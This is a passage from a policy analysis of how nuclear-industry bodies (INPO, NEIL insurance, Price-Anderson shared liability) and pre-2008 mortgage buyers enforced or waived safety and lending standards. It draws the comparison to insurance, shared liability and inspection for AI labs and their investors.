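If a company doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. INPO must also make sure the NRC hears of any violation of federal rules that the company has failed to report.

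INPO cannot close a plant or revoke its license. Suspension from INPO is a serious threat mainly because it could put a company's insurance at risk.

### What the insurer does with the results

The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating the site after an accident. Only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells this coverage, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders.

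NEIL's members have instructed INPO to share its inspection reports with NEIL, which reviews them for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant. INPO's results also affect members' premiums, but INPO does not say by how much.

A 2014 policy for the South Texas plant shows the powers that NEIL can have, though later policies may differ. Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, sent the policy to the NRC on behalf of the plant's operator. It allowed NEIL to:

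- raise the premium or the deductible if the plant broke NEIL's mandatory safety standards;
- ask the plant to take dangerous equipment out of service "without delay," and suspend coverage of that equipment if the plant refused;
- suspend coverage if the NRC ordered a reactor to shut down;
- cancel the whole policy on 60 days' notice, with the approval of NEIL's board.

The policy would also end automatically if INPO suspended the company's membership and NEIL did not hear of it within five business days. A company that reported its suspension in time would avoid automatic termination, but NEIL's board could still cancel the policy. Without the policy, the company would have to find other protection or persuade the NRC to let the plant run without any. A suspension by INPO could therefore lead to a plant's closure.

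Higher premiums are a much weaker threat. South Texas paid $4.8 million for the policy, so a 20 percent increase would have cost its owners less than $1 million a year, a small sum for a plant with two reactors.

NEIL's members also have a direct interest in one another's safety. If claims were high enough, NEIL could charge South Texas up to ten times its annual premium, or $47.9 million, to help pay for losses at other plants. South Texas would owe this even if NEIL had suspended its coverage. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reported in May 2024 that NEIL could still charge its members ten times their premiums.

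### One accident and 95 bills

NEIL's policies mainly cover damage to the plant itself. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for the public, including people who are injured or have to leave their homes. Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A court can add a 5 percent surcharge if the money might run out. With the surcharge, the total available is about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to provide more.

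The table shows what three accidents would cost the owners under the limits in force in 2025, assuming the damaged plant has one reactor.

| Damage to the public | Charge for each of the 95 reactors | Bill for a company with ten reactors elsewhere | Damage beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | None | None | None |
| $6 billion | $57.9 million | $579 million | None |
| $20 billion | $165.9 million | $1.66 billion | $3.7 billion |

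In the $6 billion case, the damaged plant's own insurance would pay the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors would split the other $5.5 billion, at $57.9 million per reactor. The owners of the 94 undamaged reactors would pay $5.44 billion, about 91 percent of the total, for an accident they did not cause.

Owners could spread the payments over several years. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so paying the $57.9 million would take three years. The NRC's national report gives a yearly limit of only $7.9 million, but that is also the size of the surcharge and may have been listed as the limit by mistake.

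### Why the others have a reason to enforce

Under the earlier test, a financier deciding whether to enforce a safety promise ignores harm to everyone else. The Price-Anderson Act turns some of that harm into a cost for other reactor operators, which also affects their financiers. If a bank has lent to the company with ten reactors, its borrower could be billed $579 million for an accident at a plant in another state.

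If pressure on a badly run plant lowered the yearly chance of a $6 billion accident there by one in a thousand, the reduction would be worth $579,000 a year to the company with ten reactors, which may not be enough to pay for a thorough inspection. It would be worth $5.4 million a year to all the other owners together. The owners therefore have a good reason to share the cost of inspections, and each has a reason to make sure the rest contribute. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

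Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that shared liability explains why INPO exists. In his account, Three Mile Island made the operators realize that the Price-Anderson Act was "a suicide pact." But the liability is probably too small to be the whole explanation. To recover its $110 million annual budget through avoided liability, INPO would have to prevent a $6 billion accident about once every 50 years. The insurance pools paid only about $71 million for Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of coverage.

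Operators had other reasons to fear an accident at someone else's plant, since it could lead to new regulations and public opposition to nuclear power. They also gain from inspections even if no accident happens, because a well-run plant breaks down less often and sells more electricity.

The Price-Anderson Act gives suppliers much less reason to enforce safety. It places all the financial liability for an accident on the plant's operator, so victims can collect without proving who was at fault. This speeds up compensation, but the company that built the reactor has less to lose from an accident. A similar law for AI could make the labs watch one another, but it would remove one of the few financial reasons Nvidia or a cloud provider might have to watch them.

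### Peach Bottom

In the 1980s, INPO's criticism reached the senior executives of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the company to shut down two reactors there because of operator misconduct and management failures, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low." Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology* reports that INPO had found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. Pate worried that poor radiation controls might let contamination spread beyond the site. He told the chairman he did not expect the staff to perform better unless the chairman acted.

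An INPO report described Peach Bottom as "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." Pate added that the behavior of the plant's shift workers reflected "a major breakdown in the management of a nuclear facility." The company's president, John H. Austin, resigned on February 3, 1988, after the report came out.

INPO probably contributed to the resignation, but the NRC had ordered the shutdown ten months earlier. The company had lost the output of two reactors and already had a strong reason to replace its leaders. INPO's report may have made it harder for those leaders to blame only the operators. Unlike most of INPO's findings, the report became public, so embarrassment may have mattered as much as the judgment of other nuclear companies.

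### Whether INPO made the plants safer

American plants have become much more reliable since 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90 percent between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). The typical plant was able to produce 82.6 percent of its maximum output in 1995 and more than 93 percent by the end of 2024. INPO also reports that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows.

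Reactors also do well in the NRC's own ratings. The NRC sorts them into five performance categories and requires any in the lowest to shut down. In one recent round of assessments, no reactor was in the bottom three categories, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants*.

Automatic shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO also says the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving the number of serious equipment and operating problems from the 2021 level.

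These figures are only indirect evidence about the risk of disaster. An automatic shutdown usually means a safety system worked, though each one also gives equipment and operators a chance to fail. Severe accidents are so rare that even a large change in their probability might not show up for decades.

Separating INPO's effect from the NRC's is even harder. Both changed how plants worked after Three Mile Island, when the NRC began to pay more attention to training and human error. Every operator joined INPO, so no American plants outside it can serve as a comparison. The two bodies also rely on each other's work. The NRC accepts training programs accredited through INPO and uses operating data that INPO collects. Owners would have wanted more output from their plants in any case.

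If plants improved soon after an INPO visit, in areas that the NRC had not recently inspected, INPO would be the more likely cause. But a researcher checking this would need each plant's scores and reports, which INPO keeps secret.

### Secrecy, a strong regulator and few newcomers

INPO defends this secrecy by arguing that plant workers speak frankly only if they trust it to keep what they say private and use it constructively. Members may not give INPO's reports to outsiders and are supposed to keep its documents out of lawsuits. NRC staff may watch some inspections if the company agrees. The secrecy probably helps inspectors learn about problems early, but people who live near a plant can't find out its score or tell whether INPO is being lenient with a company that helps fund and govern it.

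A private inspectorate also works better when a regulator can act if the inspectorate fails. In 2010 the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for the oil industry. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

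The NRC is planning to reduce some of its own inspections, which may soon provide evidence of how much INPO depends on the regulator. It intends to stop routinely sending a team every two years to check how well each plant finds and fixes its problems, though smaller, more frequent checks will partly replace those visits. It will also cut its security inspection procedures from 11 to 6. If plants do equally well under lighter federal inspection, that would suggest INPO can work well with less support from the regulator.

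The small number of operators also helps, because the chief executives of twenty-two companies can know one another. A newcomer needs a federal license before it can run a reactor. INPO expects more newcomers as companies plan new kinds of reactors, and in 2023 it adopted a strategy for bringing them in. An AI developer needs no comparable license, so a careless one could stay out of a voluntary institute and keep working.

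AI labs also compete more directly than most nuclear operators. An engineer from one lab who inspected another could learn how to copy its model, or exaggerate a fault to delay the model's release. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage, but that rule would be harder to enforce among labs whose methods are their most valuable secrets. Six AI companies promised in 2026 to hire outside auditors, whom they might accept more easily than inspectors from a competitor.

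### How much insurance AI labs have

AI labs have far less insurance than nuclear operators. Semafor, summarizing a Financial Times report, wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained coverage for new AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. The amount was disputed but might have been as much as $300 million, less than 2 percent of what the Price-Anderson Act makes available after a nuclear accident. According to the economics website EconoFact, OpenAI had not been able to buy as much coverage as it might need for potential lawsuits.

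Some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside money from investors. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which was five times OpenAI's reported insurance coverage. A policy the size of OpenAI's would pay for little of the damage from the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic warned investors about before its share sale.

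Insurers are reluctant to cover large AI losses partly because they have little data on past ones. Many customers may also use the same model, so a dangerous flaw in it could lead thousands of them to make claims at once. Home insurers rarely face this problem because most of the houses they cover are unlikely to burn down at the same time.

Insurers faced a similar shortage of data when they began covering cyberattacks in the 2010s. They lost a lot of money, then raised premiums, narrowed their coverage and improved their estimates of risk. They may do the same with ordinary AI failures, such as a chatbot that gives harmful advice, but they can't wait for a series of catastrophes before learning to price catastrophic risk.

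Nuclear insurers faced this problem too, and the Price-Anderson Act dealt with it by collecting most of the money only after an accident. A similar law could require, for example, six leading labs to pay up to $5 billion each toward the damages from a disaster caused by any one of them. An investor that owned 12 percent of one lab could lose about $600 million in share value because of another lab's mistake. It would have a financial reason to support inspections across the industry, including at labs where it owned no shares.

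The law would have to make sure that each lab could pay. The South Texas policy let NEIL require assurance that the plant could pay its share of other plants' losses. The plant could choose the form, such as a deposit or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. Establishing who caused the harm would also be harder than in a nuclear accident. Investigators can usually trace a radiation leak to a plant, but a criminal might have used several labs' models to plan an attack.

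An insurer that offered a lab enough coverage could still impose safety conditions only if the lab needed the policy. Anthropic could use the cash from its share sale to pay for many kinds of harm itself if it disliked an insurer's terms. A nuclear operator with that much cash would still have to show the NRC that it had secured the money for a cleanup, which in practice means buying insurance from NEIL.

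## Mortgage investors and falling lending standards before 2008

The banks that bought American home loans before 2008 had detailed rules and paid inspectors to check the loans against them, but they accepted many loans that the inspectors had failed. Because they planned to sell the loans, they had less reason to enforce their rules than American nuclear operators, which share the cost of one another's accidents, or banks that finance a dam in stages, which need it to earn money for years.

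### How a home loan reached an investor

A lender, often working through a broker, made a loan to a homebuyer and then sold the loan to an investment bank. Sometimes the same bank had lent the lender the money for it. The bank pooled thousands of loans and sold bonds that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments, a process called securitization. The lender got its money back and could lend again, the bank earned a fee, and the investors took most of the risk that borrowers would stop paying.

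Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress had created to support home lending, bundled many of the safer loans into bonds and guaranteed investors against defaults. Private banks' bonds had no such guarantee. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020) reports that the market for these private bonds grew from $1 trillion in 2003 to $2.7 trillion in 2007. Many of the loans behind them were subprime, meaning that the borrowers had poor credit.

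A bank that bought loans usually had four protections:

- written guidelines on whom the lender could lend to and how much;
- the lender's contractual promises about the quality of the loans;
- a right to make the lender buy back loans that broke those promises or defaulted soon after the sale;
- an inspection of some of the loans before the purchase.

In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman describe such measures as ways to keep lenders careful about loans they will soon sell.

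An investor who returned a bad loan could recover only what the lender was able to pay. New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender, faced growing demands to take back bad loans and went bankrupt. It had also ignored its own auditors, according to *All In*, a chapter of the report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. In one year the auditors rated the lending department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews, and an executive cut the auditors' budget.

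### What Clayton found

Clayton Holdings, the largest company inspecting home loans for banks, gave its results to the commission in 2010. According to HuffPost, it had checked 911,039 loans between January 2006 and June 2007, comparing each with the lender's guidelines and any stricter rules the bank had added.

About 54 percent of the loans Clayton checked met the standards. Another 18 percent fell short but had something to make up for it, such as a borrower with a lot of cash. The remaining 255,802, or 28 percent, failed. The banks accepted 100,653 of these anyway, which was 39 percent of the failures and 11 percent of all the loans checked.

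| Bank | Loans that failed | Failed loans the bank accepted | Accepted failures as a share of all loans checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% | 13% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% | 17% |
| JPMorgan | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% | 7% |
| UBS | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| All the banks | 28% | 39% | 11% |

These figures are a poor guide to which bank was the most careless. Vicki Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton, told the commission that Deutsche Bank had set unusually strict rules and wanted to review borderline loans itself, so it had more failures to reconsider. A loan could fail because its valuation was unsupported, or just because the credit score was 640 when the guidelines required 650. Clayton had not adjusted the data for such differences, according to the hearing transcript reproduced by Mehta (2010) in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*.

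The loans that nobody inspected were probably a bigger problem than the ones the banks waived. Clayton usually checked about 10 percent of a pool, which implies that the banks were considering about 8.2 million loans Clayton never saw. If those loans failed at the same rate as the ones it checked, about 2.3 million would have failed, more than 20 times the number the banks knowingly accepted. The estimate is rough, partly because some banks sent Clayton the loans they thought most likely to have problems. But a careful buyer would have inspected more of a pool when its sample had many failures. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, agreed at the hearing that the banks did nothing about the other 90 percent.

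Lenders could also put a rejected loan into a new pool. Fremont Investment & Loan did this until buyers had rejected the loan three times. If inspectors checked a random 10 percent of each pool, the chance that they would check a particular loan in three pools in a row was one in a thousand.

Investors learned almost none of this. The documents they received typically warned that "a substantial number" of loans might be exceptions to the guidelines, but left out how many loans the inspectors had checked or how many had failed. Clayton also offered its data to the three main rating agencies, whose grades many investors relied on. Johnson said the agencies thought the data were "great" but declined the offer because a stricter agency would have lost business to the other two.

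### Why the banks waived their own rules

Banks were competing for loans, and Johnson told the commission that a bank that rejected too many risked losing the lender to a competitor. He said the lenders probably had more power than the Wall Street buyers. Lenders also used that power to weaken inspections. Kurt Eggert, a law professor, testified that they told banks to inspect and return fewer loans if they wanted to keep buying. Johnson recalled that samples had covered 50 to 100 percent of a pool in the 1980s.

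The banks also earned fees on every bundle they sold. RBS made hundreds of millions of dollars this way while falsely telling investors that it had done the checks needed to exclude bad loans, according to the US Department of Justice's *RBS Statement of Facts*. A bank could even raise its profit by using a bad inspection report to bargain down the price of the pool, then selling the bonds without showing investors the report.

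Finally, most of the losses would fall on someone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank is buying 1,000 loans of $200,000 each and expects to earn 1 percent, or $2 million, by reselling them. Inspectors check 100 of the loans and fail 28. Rejecting those 28 would cost the bank $56,000 in profit. If it also creates a 5 percent chance that the lender will take its next pool elsewhere, the expected cost rises by $100,000, to $156,000.

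Suppose that each failed loan is 10 percentage points more likely to default than a good one, and that a default loses $80,000. The 28 loans would then add $224,000 in expected losses. A bank that planned to keep the loans would reject them, because $224,000 is more than $156,000, but a bank that planned to sell them would accept them and leave the extra expected losses to investors. Selling the loans therefore removes most of H, the harm to the financier itself in the earlier test for enforcement.

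The banks' treatment of legal problems supports this explanation. The inspectors also checked whether loans complied with consumer-protection laws, and a bank that bought an illegal loan could be liable for it. Johnson said that most clients refused to buy a loan when Clayton found a legal problem, but negotiated when it found a credit problem. The buyers, the inspectors and the competition for loans were the same in both cases, and the main difference was who would pay for the breach.

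Some banks went further than waiving rules. According to the Department of Justice, Morgan Stanley acknowledged that in April 2006 it had widened its "risk tolerance" to buy and bundle "everything possible," without telling investors. Deutsche Bank acknowledged in its $7.2 billion settlement with the department that its own reviews had found lenders' guidelines loose enough to approve anyone with "half a pulse."

 

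In a review of the research, Griffin cites a finding that 48.8 percent of the loans behind private mortgage bonds had at least one of three kinds of false information, such as an inflated valuation. He puts the banks' legal settlements at at least $137 billion. Griffin has a financial interest in this argument because he owns one firm that consults on mortgage fraud cases and another that is suing banks. But the banks' admissions support his main point, that they had inspected the loans and knew about many of the defects.

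### Loans on either side of a credit score of 620

Clayton's figures show that banks accepted loans below their standards, but not whether lenders became less careful because they could sell their loans. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) tried to measure that effect using FICO credit scores, which American lenders use to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors were wary of loans to people with scores below 620, so a loan to someone with 621 should have been easier to sell than a loan to someone with 619, although the two borrowers were almost equally risky.

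If lenders screened both borrowers equally well, the loans just above 620 should have defaulted very slightly less often. Keys and colleagues tested this on more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006, concentrating on loans with little paperwork, where lenders had to make an effort to find out whether the borrower could pay. Banks bundled more than twice as many of these loans just above the line as just below it. Those above the line defaulted within two years at a rate 10 to 25 percent higher than the 5 percent average, or roughly half to one percentage point more. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders screened borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

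For comparison, an earlier draft by Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) examined loans with full paperwork, which left less for a careless lender to overlook. The number of these loans sold jumped at a credit score of 600, but defaults did not rise significantly.

Bubb and Kaufman think the study misread the cutoff, which they trace to instructions that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave lenders in the 1990s. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review of borrowers with credit scores above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and the most detailed one below 620. Both companies built the cutoffs into software that most lenders used, even for loans they meant to keep. A lender would therefore have examined a borrower with a score of 619 more closely than one with 620, whether or not it planned to sell the loan. That alone could explain why loans just below the cutoff defaulted less.

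The original study used only loans that banks had bundled and sold, so it could not show that the share sold rose at a credit score of 620. Bubb and Kaufman examined data that also included loans the lenders kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold did not. The jumps persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down.

Keys and his three co-authors replied that private buyers and Fannie and Freddie operated in separate markets, and that combining them hid the effect. Keys, Seru and Vig later included loans held by banks in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012) and still found weaker screening of subprime loans with little paperwork. Lenders had become less careful about details that investors never saw. Bubb and Kaufman found that many loans had passed between the two supposedly separate markets, and in *Securitization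 and moral hazard* (2014) they maintained that credit-score cutoffs could not settle the question.

Their objection makes the 10 to 25 percent figure an unreliable measure of what resale did to lending. It does not show that resale was harmless, and it does not affect the evidence from Clayton and the legal settlements. It also provides an example of financiers successfully setting standards. Fannie and Freddie got lenders across the country to follow their screening rules by writing the rules into contracts and software, monitoring lenders, and threatening to stop buying from those that disobeyed. Both sides of the dispute accept that buyers can make lenders more careful by monitoring them.

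### Making sellers keep some of the risk

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires companies that bundle loans to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Under the final rule, adopted by regulators in 2014, they can keep 5 percent of every class of bond in a deal, or a slice that takes the first losses and is worth 5 percent of the whole deal.

In the invented example, the 28 failed loans carried $224,000 of extra expected losses, and rejecting them cost the bank $156,000. A bank that kept 5 percent of every class would bear only $11,200 of those losses, so it would still accept the loans. A bank that kept a $10 million first-loss slice would bear all $224,000 as long as the pool's total losses stayed below $10 million, so it would reject them. If a crash wiped out the slice, investors would bear any further losses.

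It is hard to tell from home loans whether the rule worked. Regulators exempted loans that met certain standards, such as documented income, and accepted Fannie's and Freddie's guarantees as a substitute for keeping 5 percent, so the rule covered few new home loans. Dodd-Frank also made lenders check that borrowers could repay, and investors had already stopped buying most new private mortgage bonds. Any of these changes could explain more careful lending after the crisis.

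Experience from before the rule suggests that keeping some risk is not enough, because a financier that wants volume badly enough may waive its rules even when it will bear the losses. Griffin notes that banks held many of their own mortgage bonds and lost heavily on them. Freddie Mac guaranteed loans against default, yet it accepted 60 percent of the loans that failed Clayton's review, a higher share than any bank in the table. It may have expected rising house prices to cover the losses, and it also had government targets to meet. Johnson, who had earlier worked at Washington Mutual, testified that Freddie Mac paid the bank $100 million in 2003 for a deal meant only to help Freddie Mac reach an affordable housing target.

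### When a contractual safeguard fails

The mortgage banks' safeguards failed because the party entitled to enforce them earned more by allowing a deal that breached them than it expected to lose as a result. The investors who would bear the rest of the loss did not know about the breach in time to object.

We can check whether this condition holds for an AI funder by comparing what it earns from the lab's growth with how much of a loss it would bear. Amazon can own up to 12 percent of Anthropic. If a disaster destroyed $400 billion of Anthropic's value, an investor with that stake would lose $48 billion, so Amazon has much more at risk than a bank that has sold its loans. It would still bear little of the harm to the public. Amazon's position would be closer to the mortgage banks' if it sold most of its shares and kept its $110 billion cloud contract. With a 1 percent stake, it would lose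 $4 billion in the same disaster, while its income from Anthropic would still depend on how much computing Anthropic bought.
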